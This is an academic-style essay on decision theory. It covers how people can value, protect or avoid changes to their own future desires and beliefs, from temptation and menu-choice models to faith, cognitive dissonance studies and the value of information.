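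Suppose the present Fernando values the donation at 8 and the portraits at 2, while the retired Fernando values them at 3 and 7. If the present self has weight w, donating scores 8w + 3(1 − w) and the portraits score 2w + 7(1 − w), so Fernando should sign if w is above 0.4. Burri objects that the rational part of Pettigrew's theory allows any w, and so gives Fernando no guidance. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that resemble the present one, which favours signing. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and expects to become charitable. If her present self has the retired Fernando's values, her later self has the present Fernando's, and her present self has weight 0.7, the portraits score 5.5 and the donation 4.5. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory permits this but does not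 require it.

Pettigrew also considers and rejects a solution based on higher-order utilities, which would let people rank the values they might have. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that the idea deserves more than its roughly three pages, especially since it reappears in a later chapter. Higher-order utilities are the natural way to describe Giang. They would also let Fernanda count her future charity as an improvement if she sees it as one, but they would not help her if she has no view about which values are better.

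### Changes that people cannot assess beforehand

All these proposals assume that people can estimate how much their later selves will value things. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul denies this for some of life's biggest choices. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for them, and that the experience may also change what they care about most. They therefore can't assign a utility to becoming a parent, so they can't choose by comparing expected utilities.

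Pettigrew replies that people can assign probabilities to their own future utilities, as they do to other things they are uncertain about. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.6 to parenthood being worth 9 to them and 0.4 to its being worth 2, while staying childless is worth 5. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which is higher than 5. The person can base these probabilities on what happened to other people. Pettigrew, for example, has seen some friends become parents and come to value time with their new child more than time with friends.

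Paul answers that anyone who chose this way would be relying on statistics about strangers instead of their own point of view, so the choice would not be authentically theirs. This claim is weaker than the original, because Paul now grants that there is a number to use and objects only to relying on it. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. A person can want this or not without knowing what their later desires will be.

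### What a choice of menu reveals

A person's choice at the moment of temptation doesn't reveal much about whether they want to keep the desire behind it. Someone who always orders a rich dessert may be happy to love rich desserts or may wish they didn't. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, economists can distinguish the two by looking at an earlier choice, such as which restaurant the person books. A person who is happy to love dessert has no reason to avoid a restaurant that serves it. Economists model these two choices by having a person first pick a menu and later pick something from it.

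Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give the value of a menu A as:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are over the options on the menu. The function u measures how good an option is when the person is committed to it, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces the person's utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one chosen.

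Suppose a diner has u(salad) = 5, u(cake) = 2, v(salad) = 0 and v(cake) = 2.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {salad, cake} | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| {cake} | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The diner chooses salad from the full menu because its u + v is 5, against 4 for cake. But resisting the cake lowers the full menu's value by 2, so the diner would rather have a menu without it. If v(cake) were 4, the diner would choose cake, whose u + v would be 6. The full menu would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone, so a diner who expects to give in gains nothing from having salad on the menu.

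Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Three are versions of the usual expected utility axioms. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This rules out someone who wants to keep both options open because they don't know what they will feel like eating. It also rules out someone who ranks the menu with both cake and salad last because choosing cake when salad was available would make them feel guilty.

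Beth, the sophisticated walker from Evans and colleagues' example, avoids the donut store because she knows that she would go in, whereas the diner who expects to choose salad has a different reason to avoid the cake. Models of people like Beth go back to the economist Robert Strotz, who described people whose preferences change between planning and acting. In his model, removing an option can help the self who plans and hurt the self who acts. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that preferences do not change in their model. The diner has one ranking of menus, and removing the cake leaves them unambiguously better off. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* makes a similar distinction between people with several conflicting preferences and people whose single preference changes over time. The diner belongs in the first group and the Russian in the second.

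### Whether a preference for a smaller menu is second-order

The title of Nehring (2006), *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, suggests one way to understand the diner. The diner gives up an option they would not have taken and gains only relief from a craving, which looks like a preference about a desire.

The diner, on the other hand, ranks only menus, and this ranking is an ordinary preference of the kind economists assign to everyone. The craving enters through v, which is fixed in the formula and not something the diner can choose. Suppose a pill could remove the craving, so that v(cake) = 0 and the full menu would be worth 5 instead of 3. The formula does not imply that the diner would pay up to 2 for the pill, because it compares menus for a person with a given v, not one v with another. A diner who thought it cowardly to take a pill for a craving could have exactly the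 same ranking of menus. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, "I crave cake" is a proposition the diner can rank.

Ji argues that when the menu is fixed, a preference for behaving as if one had a certain preference produces the same behaviour as a first-order preference. Detecting it therefore requires varying the menu. The pill example suggests that varying the menu is still not enough to detect a preference about a craving.

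The planner-reward model can easily represent the diner if the state includes the menu. R assigns 5 to eating salad when it is the only option, 3 to eating salad when cake is also available, and 2 to eating cake in either case, all divided by 5 to keep them within the model's bounds. A rational planner then books the restaurant without cake. If R contained only u, a rational planner would be indifferent to whether cake was on the menu, and the modeller would have to treat the diner's avoidance of menus with cake as a bias in p.

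### Evidence from experiments

Lipman and Pesendorfer describe several studies of whether people choose to restrict themselves. In an experiment by Marco Casari, 65 percent of participants reversed their choice between $100 and a later $110 when both payments moved further into the future. Of these, 61.5 percent committed themselves to the larger payment when commitment was free, but only 17.9 percent did so when it cost $2. For "Tying Odysseus to the Mast", Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered bank customers an account that locked their savings until a chosen date or until they had saved a chosen amount. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 28.8 percent took it.

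Outside such studies, demand seems weaker. Lecture slides from Columbia University note that behavioural economists devised most formal commitment devices, and that few people use them.

None of these results shows whether people restrict themselves because they expect to give in or because resisting is unpleasant. To find out, researchers have to observe what people do when they want the smaller menu but get the larger one. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, created this situation in a laboratory at New York University with 120 participants.

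Each participant wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone with a show of surprise. The participants then learned that they would watch a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, at unpredictable moments, the computer would ask for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer would earn $2. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers. The task lasted 45 minutes, though participants expected it could take an hour.

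Before starting, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and deciding during the task. Half the time, the computer ignored the ranking and let the participant decide during the task, so many who wanted no access still had to make that choice. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those the participant had ranked higher, which gave participants a reason to rank the menus honestly. Toussaert also asked how much money they would pay, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a menu they had ranked higher.

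The most common ranking, given by 43 people (35.8 percent), put no access first, deciding later second and certain access last. The diner likewise ranks salad first, both second and cake last. If participants had ranked the menus at random, 7.7 percent would have given this ranking. When Toussaert counted only preferences that people would pay for, the share fell to 23.3 percent, and the largest group, at 30 percent, was people who were not tempted. Only 2.5 percent put no access first and ranked the other two menus equally, as people like Beth would if they were certain of giving in.

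Nearly all of the 43 expected to resist. When Toussaert asked them to guess what someone with the same ranking would do, only one guessed that the person would read the story. Of the 27 who had to decide during the task, one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who faced the choice. Those of the 43 who were interested in the story would pay an average of 20 cents to have it removed, compared with 7 cents for the rest. People who thought they were more likely to give in would not pay more.

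This is good evidence that some people avoid temptations they expect to resist, but weaker evidence about how common such people are, since the stakes were small, the experiment took less than two hours, and there was little else in the room to distract anyone. About a third of participants ranked deciding later above both other menus, which Set Betweenness doesn't allow. This share roughly halved when Toussaert counted only preferences that people would pay for.

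The results do not establish that participants minded being curious, because someone who cared only about the money could also have wanted the story out of the way to avoid being distracted. Of those with no access to the story, 51.7 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32.2 percent of those who could decide during the task. The gap remained about as large when Toussaert controlled for how people had ranked the menus, but was only marginally significant. A test of whether people minded the curiosity itself would have to offer them a way to stop being curious while the story was still available.

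## Wanting to keep a faith

People can protect their beliefs much as they protect their desires. The Russian could avoid the tsar's court to remain a socialist, and a religious person can avoid sceptical books to remain religious. Armstrong's post describes someone who avoids sceptical arguments even though she thinks they could not shake her faith.

### What the believer thinks and wants

Armstrong's believer has a religious faith that is in fact mistaken. She wants to go on believing for ever, and she flinches from certain sceptical arguments. But she is also sure that her deity would protect her from doubt if she ever decided to look into them. She has three separate attitudes:

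- a belief about the world, that her deity exists;
- a preference about her future belief, that she should go on believing this;
- a belief about her future belief, that she would go on believing it even if she studied the arguments.

Having a faith and wanting to have it often occur separately. An atheist may wish to believe. A religious man may wish to lose a faith that makes him feel guilty. A student may believe, expect to lose her faith at university, and not mind.

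The three attitudes of Armstrong's believer are consistent. She can want to keep a belief she thinks is true, and she can want something she already expects to happen. Her confidence about the future even depends on her faith, since only a deity that exists could protect her.

Her flinch is harder to explain. If the protection is certain, she will still believe next year whether or not she reads the arguments. Either choice satisfies her wish to keep believing, so the wish gives her no reason to avoid the arguments.

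Suppose she is only 95 percent sure that her deity exists, and thinks that without its protection she would have an even chance of losing her faith. Reading the arguments then carries a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of losing it, which might be enough to put her off. But she could lose her faith only if her deity did not exist, so reading could never make her lose a true belief. Someone who wanted to believe only if the faith was true would therefore have nothing to fear from reading. If her wish explains her reluctance to read, she must want to keep her faith even if it is false.

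The flinch may also have nothing to do with her future beliefs. She may find the arguments unpleasant, or think her deity would dislike being put to the test. It could also be a reflex that conflicts with what she believes. Armstrong's post mentions someone who believes roller coasters are perfectly safe but rides them for the feeling of danger. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic response an "alief". The believer might likewise feel threatened by arguments she thinks are harmless. A modeller could then put the flinch in the planner, p, rather than in the reward function, R.

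### Expecting the evidence to mislead

Someone might avoid arguments against a belief because they expect those arguments to be misleading. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed that this can seem reasonable for anything a person knows. His puzzle, which he had discovered by 1972, goes roughly as follows:

1. If I know something, it is true.
2. Any evidence against a truth is misleading.
3. So if I know something, I know that any evidence against it is misleading.
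4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So if I know something, I can decide now to disregard all future evidence against it.

Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, calls this conclusion dogmatism. It is hard to accept because people know many things and still ought to listen when challenged.

Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose I know my car is in the car park, and then a towing company phones to say it has taken the car. Even if the call is a mistake, I no longer know where my car is, so I no longer know that the call is misleading and can't dismiss it on that ground. This explains why people should not ignore evidence once they have it. But it doesn't rule out deciding beforehand not to answer the phone, which is closer to what the believer does.

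Simpson, in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the third step, arguing that a person can know something without being in a position to know that all the evidence against it is misleading. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, objects that people's attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know, which may be false. Anyone who understands this should remain open to evidence against their beliefs. Biro's reply applies to Armstrong's believer. Her faith is false, so she does not know that her deity exists, but she would find Kripke's argument just as convincing as someone who did know would.

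People sometimes have good reason to avoid misleading evidence. Someone who knows they are easily swayed by skilful speakers may do well to skip a film about a conspiracy theory, especially if they have no time to check its claims. But the believer can't give this reason, because she expects her deity to protect her from doubt and so should expect a misleading argument to do her no harm.

### Faith as a commitment to act

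The believer's reluctance might instead be part of having faith. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, rejects the idea that faith means believing more strongly than the evidence supports. In Buchak's account, a person has faith that X, expressed by an act A, if they meet three conditions:

- They perform A.
- A is a risk on X, meaning that they prefer A to some alternative if X is true and prefer the alternative if X is false.
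- They prefer committing to A now to examining more evidence before deciding.

In Buchak's example, a man finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence about whether his wife is unfaithful. Opening it to decide how to treat her would show a lack of faith. He could still open it in public to prove her innocence, as long as his own conduct did not depend on what was inside.

Whether such faith is rational depends on what more evidence could do. Buchak considers someone deciding whether to become a monk. Becoming a monk has a utility of 10 if God exists and 0 if not, while ordinary life has a utility of 1 either way. A person who thinks the probability that God exists is 0.9 gets an expected utility of 9 from becoming a monk, and so should become one.

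Suppose this person could first study the arguments against God's existence. The following numbers are invented. The study has a 0.04 chance of weakening the person's faith if God exists, and a 0.9 chance if God does not. If it did weaken their faith, the person's probability that God exists would fall from 0.9 to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.09), or about 0.29. But becoming a monk has the higher expected utility whenever this probability is above 0.1, so the person would still become one.

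The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence raises expected utility if it might change what a person does, and makes no difference otherwise. The prospective monk is therefore indifferent about whether to study the arguments, and needs some further reason to prefer not to.

One reason is that waiting may make becoming a monk less valuable. If the study would reduce that value from 10 to 9.9 when God exists, studying first would have an expected utility of only 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91.

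Another is aversion to risk. Buchak thinks expected utility theory is too strict, because people can rationally give more weight to worse outcomes. A simple version of Buchak's alternative starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Under this rule, a person should become a monk only if the probability that God exists is above about 0.32, so a bad result would now change the decision. Studying first leads to 10 with probability 0.864, to 1 with probability 0.126, and to 0 with probability 0.01. It scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.864² × 9, or about 7.7, which is less than the 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 for committing now.

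| | Commit now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no cost of waiting | 9 | 9 |
| Expected utility, waiting costs 0.1 | 9 | 8.91 |
| Risk-averse rule, no cost of waiting | 8.1 | 7.7 |

The risk-averse person avoids the arguments even when studying them is free, because they might be misleading and the person would then miss a good life as a monk in a world where God exists.

Buchak's later paper, *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), extends the idea to evidence that arrives after the commitment. According to Buchak, faith lets people carry out long and risky projects that they might otherwise abandon. For example, a monk who gave up whenever he had doubts would never find out what a whole religious life was like.

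This account makes some faith rational, but it does not fit Armstrong's believer well. Buchak's monk commits to an act and can keep that commitment while becoming much less sure that God exists, whereas Armstrong's believer wants the belief itself to last. She also thinks she does not face the risk that makes the monk avoid arguments, since her deity would keep misleading ones from affecting her. If she is certain that her deity exists, Buchak would not call her attitude faith, because someone who is certain of a claim takes no risk by acting on it.

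Some people seem to have faith without the preference that Buchak requires. A nun in a spiritual crisis might look for more evidence, in theology and its critics, before deciding whether to stay in her convent. Few people would say that she had already lost her faith. *Faith is weakly positive* (Jackson, 2025) argues for a different condition, that faith requires a positive attitude to what one has faith in. This attitude can be weaker than an outright desire, and may be only a desire to have that desire. The nun could meet this condition if she no longer wanted God to exist but wished that she did.

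Buchak also considers whether looking for evidence could damage a relationship, including a relationship with God. A wife might be hurt that her husband opened the envelope. Buchak suspects that the hurt usually comes from the husband's low opinion of her, or from how little he values the marriage, and that his lack of faith does no further harm. The believer may disagree. If she thinks her deity wants her trust and would regard reading the arguments as distrust, she has a reason to avoid them even if they could never change her mind.

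### Believing that it is good to believe

A believer who wants to keep their faith may not fully believe. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished belief in God from "belief in belief", the view that believing in God is good and that people should encourage it. Many religious people hold both, but someone can hold only the second. An atheist, for example, might think that religion keeps people honest and be sorry to see it decline.

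Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, applied the idea to people who misjudge their own beliefs. His essay "Belief in Belief" (2007) uses a story by the astronomer Carl Sagan about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, the man says it is invisible. When the visitor suggests listening for its breathing or throwing flour into the air to reveal its shape, the man says that it makes no noise and that flour passes through it. The man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of him must expect the garage to look empty. Yudkowsky thinks such a man may believe that he ought to believe in the dragon, and honestly mistake this for believing in it.

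The religious believer's flinch looks similar. She says her deity would protect her, but she behaves as if it would not. Her avoidance makes sense if she expects the arguments to damage her faith and thinks having faith is good. Unlike the explanations based on misleading evidence, this one does not require her to fear something she thinks cannot happen.

However, a flinch is weak evidence of what someone believes. A nervous passenger may grip the armrest during turbulence while sincerely believing the plane is safe, and would probably bet a good deal of money on it. The man with the dragon shows more than nerves, because he has the right excuse for each test before anyone runs it. The believer would resemble him more closely if she could already explain why her deity might fail to protect her on a given occasion.

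### Pascal and reasons for believing

If belief is good to have, people who lack it may want to acquire it. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists, and even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Pascal imagined a reader who accepted this argument but still could not believe. He advised the reader to copy others who had overcome the same problem by acting as if they already believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal thought this would lead the reader to believe.

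Pascal's reader has an instrumental preference about his own future beliefs. He wants to believe in God in order to get into heaven, and would have no need to believe if God also admitted honest doubters. His reward function, R, can therefore assign value to heaven alone.

Many philosophers object that such benefits are the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Offering someone a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true. Buchak's account of rational belief also excludes reasons of this kind. Replying to a critic in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), she wrote that people shouldn't "manufacture high credences [degrees of belief] when the evidence doesn't yield them".

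The objection does not show that wanting to believe is a mistake. The million dollars is an excellent reason to want to believe that the number of stars is even, and to take a pill that would produce the belief, but a bad reason for thinking that the number is even. Pascal respected this difference when he told his reader to take up religious practices rather than to believe at will.

Armstrong's believer is in an easier position than Pascal's reader because she already believes, so she does not have to form a belief against her evidence. She only has to avoid new evidence, and can respond properly to what she already has. She can do this without breaking a rule that people should believe what their evidence supports. But if she notices what she is doing, she gains new evidence, because she learns that she would probably still believe even if there were good arguments against her faith. Her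 continued belief is therefore a poor sign that her faith is true.

### Keeping a faith to stay in a group

Religious people may also want to keep their faith for the sake of the people who share it. Armstrong's post considers groups that press their members to hold certain beliefs and preferences, and concludes that they pose no special problem for the planner-reward model. Armstrong thinks a strong desire to belong underlies the loyalty, and that once a modeller has identified this desire, "all the rest become instrumental". A member may find ways to stay in the group without changing their beliefs, but if not, they can rationally sacrifice their beliefs to stay.

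This works well for someone who goes to church mainly to see friends. Suppose the congregation offered to welcome her just as warmly whatever she believed. If she then stopped caring whether she kept her faith, her wish to keep it was instrumental, and R only has to assign value to belonging.

Psychologists have found some support for this kind of explanation. In *When Beliefs Yield*, Cohen suggests that supporters of capital punishment might cling to the belief that it deters crime because this reinforces their identity as conservatives. Evidence against the belief would then threaten a source of self-esteem. Cohen and two colleagues found that people were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment after they had affirmed another source of self-worth. This makes sense if people defend a belief partly for the self-esteem it gives them.

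Armstrong's reduction is less convincing when belief is part of what belonging means. A woman might want to share her congregation's faith, and feel like an impostor if she sang the hymns without believing the words. Even if the other members never found out, she would lack what she wanted. For her, believing is part of belonging rather than a way to achieve it, so her reward function would have to depend on what she believed even if belonging was her only goal.

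Conversely, someone's loyalty to a congregation may depend on their loyalty to its faith. They may love the congregation because they think its teaching is true, and would leave if it changed that teaching.

### What people do when their faith is under threat

The best-known study of threatened faith is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before the flood. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group under false pretences. They reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the most committed members became more convinced and began seeking converts. The book helped to launch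 Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and try to reduce it.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly unsealed archives and concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this. Members had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. For example, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them had published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

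Afterwards the group dissolved. Martin told the editor of a magazine about flying saucers that she had not really expected them to pick her up physically. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Festinger's accounts of how committed the group was also disagree. The 1956 book described only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing as heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

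The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he went outside, told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith, and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything for the cause, and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened, and soon wrote a message saying that the flood had been cancelled because of the group's goodness.

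Laughead's speech sounds like belief in belief. His sacrifices gave him a reason to want the prophecy to be true, but they were not evidence that it was. Yet he also said in the speech that he had no doubt, and he was trying to comfort Riecken, who was pretending to have lost his faith. So it is hard to tell whether Laughead was describing his own state of mind or encouraging Riecken.

The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who accepts that the study had ethical problems but doubts that they undermine cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks. Gulyas points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued in the paper that, by the psychologists' own standards, only belief in Martin's prophecy or her reinterpretation of it counts, not a general belief in aliens. Both points bear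 on what it means to keep a faith. Someone who wants to keep theirs may be able to give up a particular prediction and still have most of what they wanted.

In a 1975 experiment quoted in the blog post *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), Daniel Batson had 50 girls from the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey state publicly whether they believed Jesus was divine. He then gave them strong but invented evidence that Jesus was not. Believers who accepted the evidence as genuine expressed a stronger belief afterwards, while those who rejected it did not.

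This is what Festinger's theory predicts, but Batson could not decide which girls would accept the evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A girl who reported a stronger faith may also have been expressing loyalty after an upsetting attack on it rather than stronger belief. Edwards (1996) cites Batson's study among the evidence that people can't judge an argument independently of whether they already accept its conclusion. In Edwards's experiments, the size and form of this bias depended on whether people held the belief with emotional conviction.

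Choices about money can separate what people believe from what they say. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) studied followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping, who expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. They model faith as a "demand for beliefs", in which people weigh what they gain from a belief against what they lose by acting on it. In the weeks before the predicted date, the researchers offered participants choices between $5 immediately and larger sums, up to $500, payable after it. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, whereas members of another church who did not believe the prediction were usually willing to wait for a moderately larger sum.

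Someone who cares only about expected money and takes $5 now over $500 later must think there is less than a 1 percent chance of being able to collect and use the $500. The man with the dragon would have taken the later payment, just as he would have bet on an empty garage. So most of these followers seem to have believed the prediction, rather than merely thinking they ought to. Some may have had doubts but turned down the $500 because accepting it would have meant admitting them, and they valued keeping the faith more than the money.

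## Wanting to know and wanting not to know

Good's theorem implies that the prospective monk is indifferent about studying the arguments against God, and it applies to all free information. Yet some patients turn down free medical tests, and some people give up money to avoid hearing a result. The theorem assumes, among other things, that people do not care what they believe. If the other assumptions hold, refusing free information is evidence that a person does care.

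### Why free information should never hurt

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument for Good's theorem to earlier work by others, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose a person must choose an act without knowing which state the world is in, but can first look at the result e of a free experiment. After looking, they change their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which gives each state s the new probability P(s) × P(e, given s) / P(e). An act's expected utility now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each result, weighted by how probable the results are. The person's two options are therefore worth:

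Choose now = max over acts A of [sum over results e of P(e) × EU(A, given e)]

Look first = sum over results e of P(e) × [max over acts A of EU(A, given e)]

Someone who looks before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, while someone who chooses now must pick one act for all of them. Given any result, the act chosen after looking is at least as good as the one they would have chosen without looking. So looking first is never worse, and it is better if some possible result would change the choice.

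For example, suppose a patient has a 0.5 chance of being ill and must decide whether to take a treatment. Taking it when healthy gives 0.3 units less utility than doing nothing, and doing nothing when ill gives 0.6 units less than taking it. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from taking the treatment and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from doing nothing, so the patient takes the treatment. A conclusive test would prevent both mistakes, so it is worth 0.15 units.

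Less accurate tests are worth less. If a test is right 80 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance of illness to 0.2, and the patient skips the treatment, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. After a positive result the patient takes it, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The average is 0.09, so this test is worth 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06. A test that is right 60 percent of the time can lower the chance of illness only to 0.4. The patient would skip the treatment only if that chance were below 1/3, so this test is worth nothing, though it does no harm.

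The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, including time, pain and other people's reactions.
- Looking changes neither the state of the world nor how well each act would work.
- The person expects to update by Bayes' rule.
- They maximise expected utility, and expect to go on doing so with the same utility function.
- Their utility depends on acts and states, not on what they believe.

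Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions, several of which can fail even for people who don't care what they believe. In an example from Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), a person walks down the street staring at a phone, and everyone else has to step aside. Ignorance helps this person because other people can see it. A former smoker who believes that cigarettes are more dangerous than they are might avoid the true figures for fear of starting again. Buchak's risk-averse monk has another reason to avoid information, since he does not maximise expected utility.

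### When belief itself has value

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, dropped the last assumption and extended expected utility theory to people who have feelings about the future while they wait to learn what will happen. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, describe this as a two-period model in which a person's utility in the first period depends partly on the probabilities they assign at that time to outcomes in the second.

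Let q be the probability the patient assigns to being healthy, and suppose that holding this belief gives them utility u(q) = √q. This function rises steeply and then flattens, so raising q from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5, as much as raising it from 0.25 to 1. If q is 0.5, not knowing is worth √0.5, or about 0.707. A conclusive test is equally likely to make the patient certain they are healthy or certain they are ill, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

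Adding the practical benefit of 0.15 brings the test's value to 0.65. This is still less than 0.707, so the patient refuses it. If the loss from taking the treatment needlessly were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the practical benefit would be 0.25 and the test's value would be 0.75, so the patient would accept it.

A function that bends like √q is concave, meaning its value at the average of two points is higher than the average of its values at those points. A convex function bends the other way and makes the patient curious. If u(q) = q², not knowing is worth only 0.25, and the patient would give up as much as 0.25 for a conclusive test with no practical use.

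| Value of believing q | Not knowing | Conclusive test, without practical benefit | Attitude to useless information |
|---|---|---|---|
| √q (concave) | 0.707 | 0.5 | avoids it |
| q (straight line) | 0.5 | 0.5 | indifferent |
| q² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | seeks it |

All three patients would rather be sure of their health than sure of an illness, but only the first avoids the test. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect a test to change q on average, because the possible rises and falls balance out. A person who prefers good news will therefore avoid information only if losing the hope they have would hurt more than becoming sure of their health would help.

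Caplin and Leahy also showed that feelings of anticipation can make people inconsistent over time. The patient values hope only while waiting. Afterwards, they may wish they had taken the test and made the right decision about treatment.

### What these models cannot explain

Eliaz and Spiegler found that a person's choices between sources of information can't reveal which of two beliefs the person would rather have. Suppose a second patient's feelings are √q − 2q, so that certainty of health is worth −1 and certainty of illness is worth 0. With q at 0.5, not knowing is worth 0.707 − 1 = −0.293 and a conclusive test is worth −0.5. The difference is about 0.207, the same as for the first patient. The two patients' differences match for every test and every starting belief, because no test changes the average value of q, so subtracting 2q lowers every option by the same amount.

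These two patients want to believe opposite things but choose the same tests. For the same reason, if a religious person updates honestly on whatever they read, an observer who sees only which books they read cannot tell whether they hope to keep their faith or lose it.

Eliaz and Spiegler also considered a patient who prefers more accurate tests when fairly sure of being healthy but less accurate ones when fairly sure of being ill. This seems natural, but a utility function over beliefs cannot produce it. Suppose that when q is 0.95 the patient prefers a conclusive test to every other test. One vaguer test would prove them healthy with a probability of about 0.93 and otherwise lower q to 0.3. The conclusive test is equivalent to taking this vaguer test and then, if q falls to 0.3, finding out the truth. A patient who prefers the conclusive test must therefore prefer to find out when q is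 0.3, so a patient who starts at 0.3 should want the test too. The same argument works for any other value in place of 0.3.

This result depends on the patient preferring the conclusive test to every vaguer one. Many real patients can choose only between a conclusive test and no test. Such a patient could accept the test when confident and refuse it when worried without contradicting the model.

Another result concerns biased sources. A doctoral student can choose an honest adviser, a lenient one who sometimes praises a bad thesis, or a tough one who sometimes criticises a good thesis. Many students might rank the lenient adviser first and the tough one last. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that no utility function over beliefs produces this ranking consistently as the student's starting belief varies.

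Praise from a lenient adviser is less convincing when the student knows the adviser is lenient. Suppose the student thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the thesis is good. An honest adviser praises all good theses and no bad ones, so the student has a 0.6 chance of hearing praise, which would make them certain the thesis is good. A lenient adviser who also praises half of all bad theses gives praise with probability 0.8, but this praise raises the student's confidence only to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

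Eliaz and Spiegler do not conclude that people are indifferent to their own beliefs. They discuss three ways to repair the model:

- Replace expected utility with another rule. They see no convincing way to choose one.
- Let utility depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one, so that a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 feels worse than a rise from 0.1 to 0.5. But today's earlier belief was yesterday's later one, and no choice can reveal how a person ranks the same final belief reached from two different starting points.
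- Drop Bayes' rule. A student who takes all praise at face value gets more comfort from a lenient adviser.

They favour the third, which means a modeller who includes a person's feelings about beliefs may also have to include errors in how the person forms those beliefs.

### Truth, comfort, certainty and good decisions

A person who wants a test may want the truth for its own sake, an end to uncertainty, or only to decide well about treatment. Someone who refuses the test may want comfort. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, discusses the pragmatic value of information separately from its epistemic value, which concerns the beliefs themselves.

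A wish for truth depends on both the belief and the world. One way to score it is 1 − (1 − q)² if the patient is healthy and 1 − q² if they are ill. Being certain and right scores 1, and being certain and wrong scores 0. A patient who doesn't know which they are expects a score of:

q × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − q²] = 1 − q(1 − q)

This is 0.75 when q is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as q approaches either 0 or 1.

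Suppose another patient doesn't care about truth but hates uncertainty. This patient values any belief q at 1 − q(1 − q), whether or not it is correct, and will make the same choice about every test as the patient who loves truth. Both are curious, because the function is convex, and both expect a reliable test to make them both more certain and more accurate.

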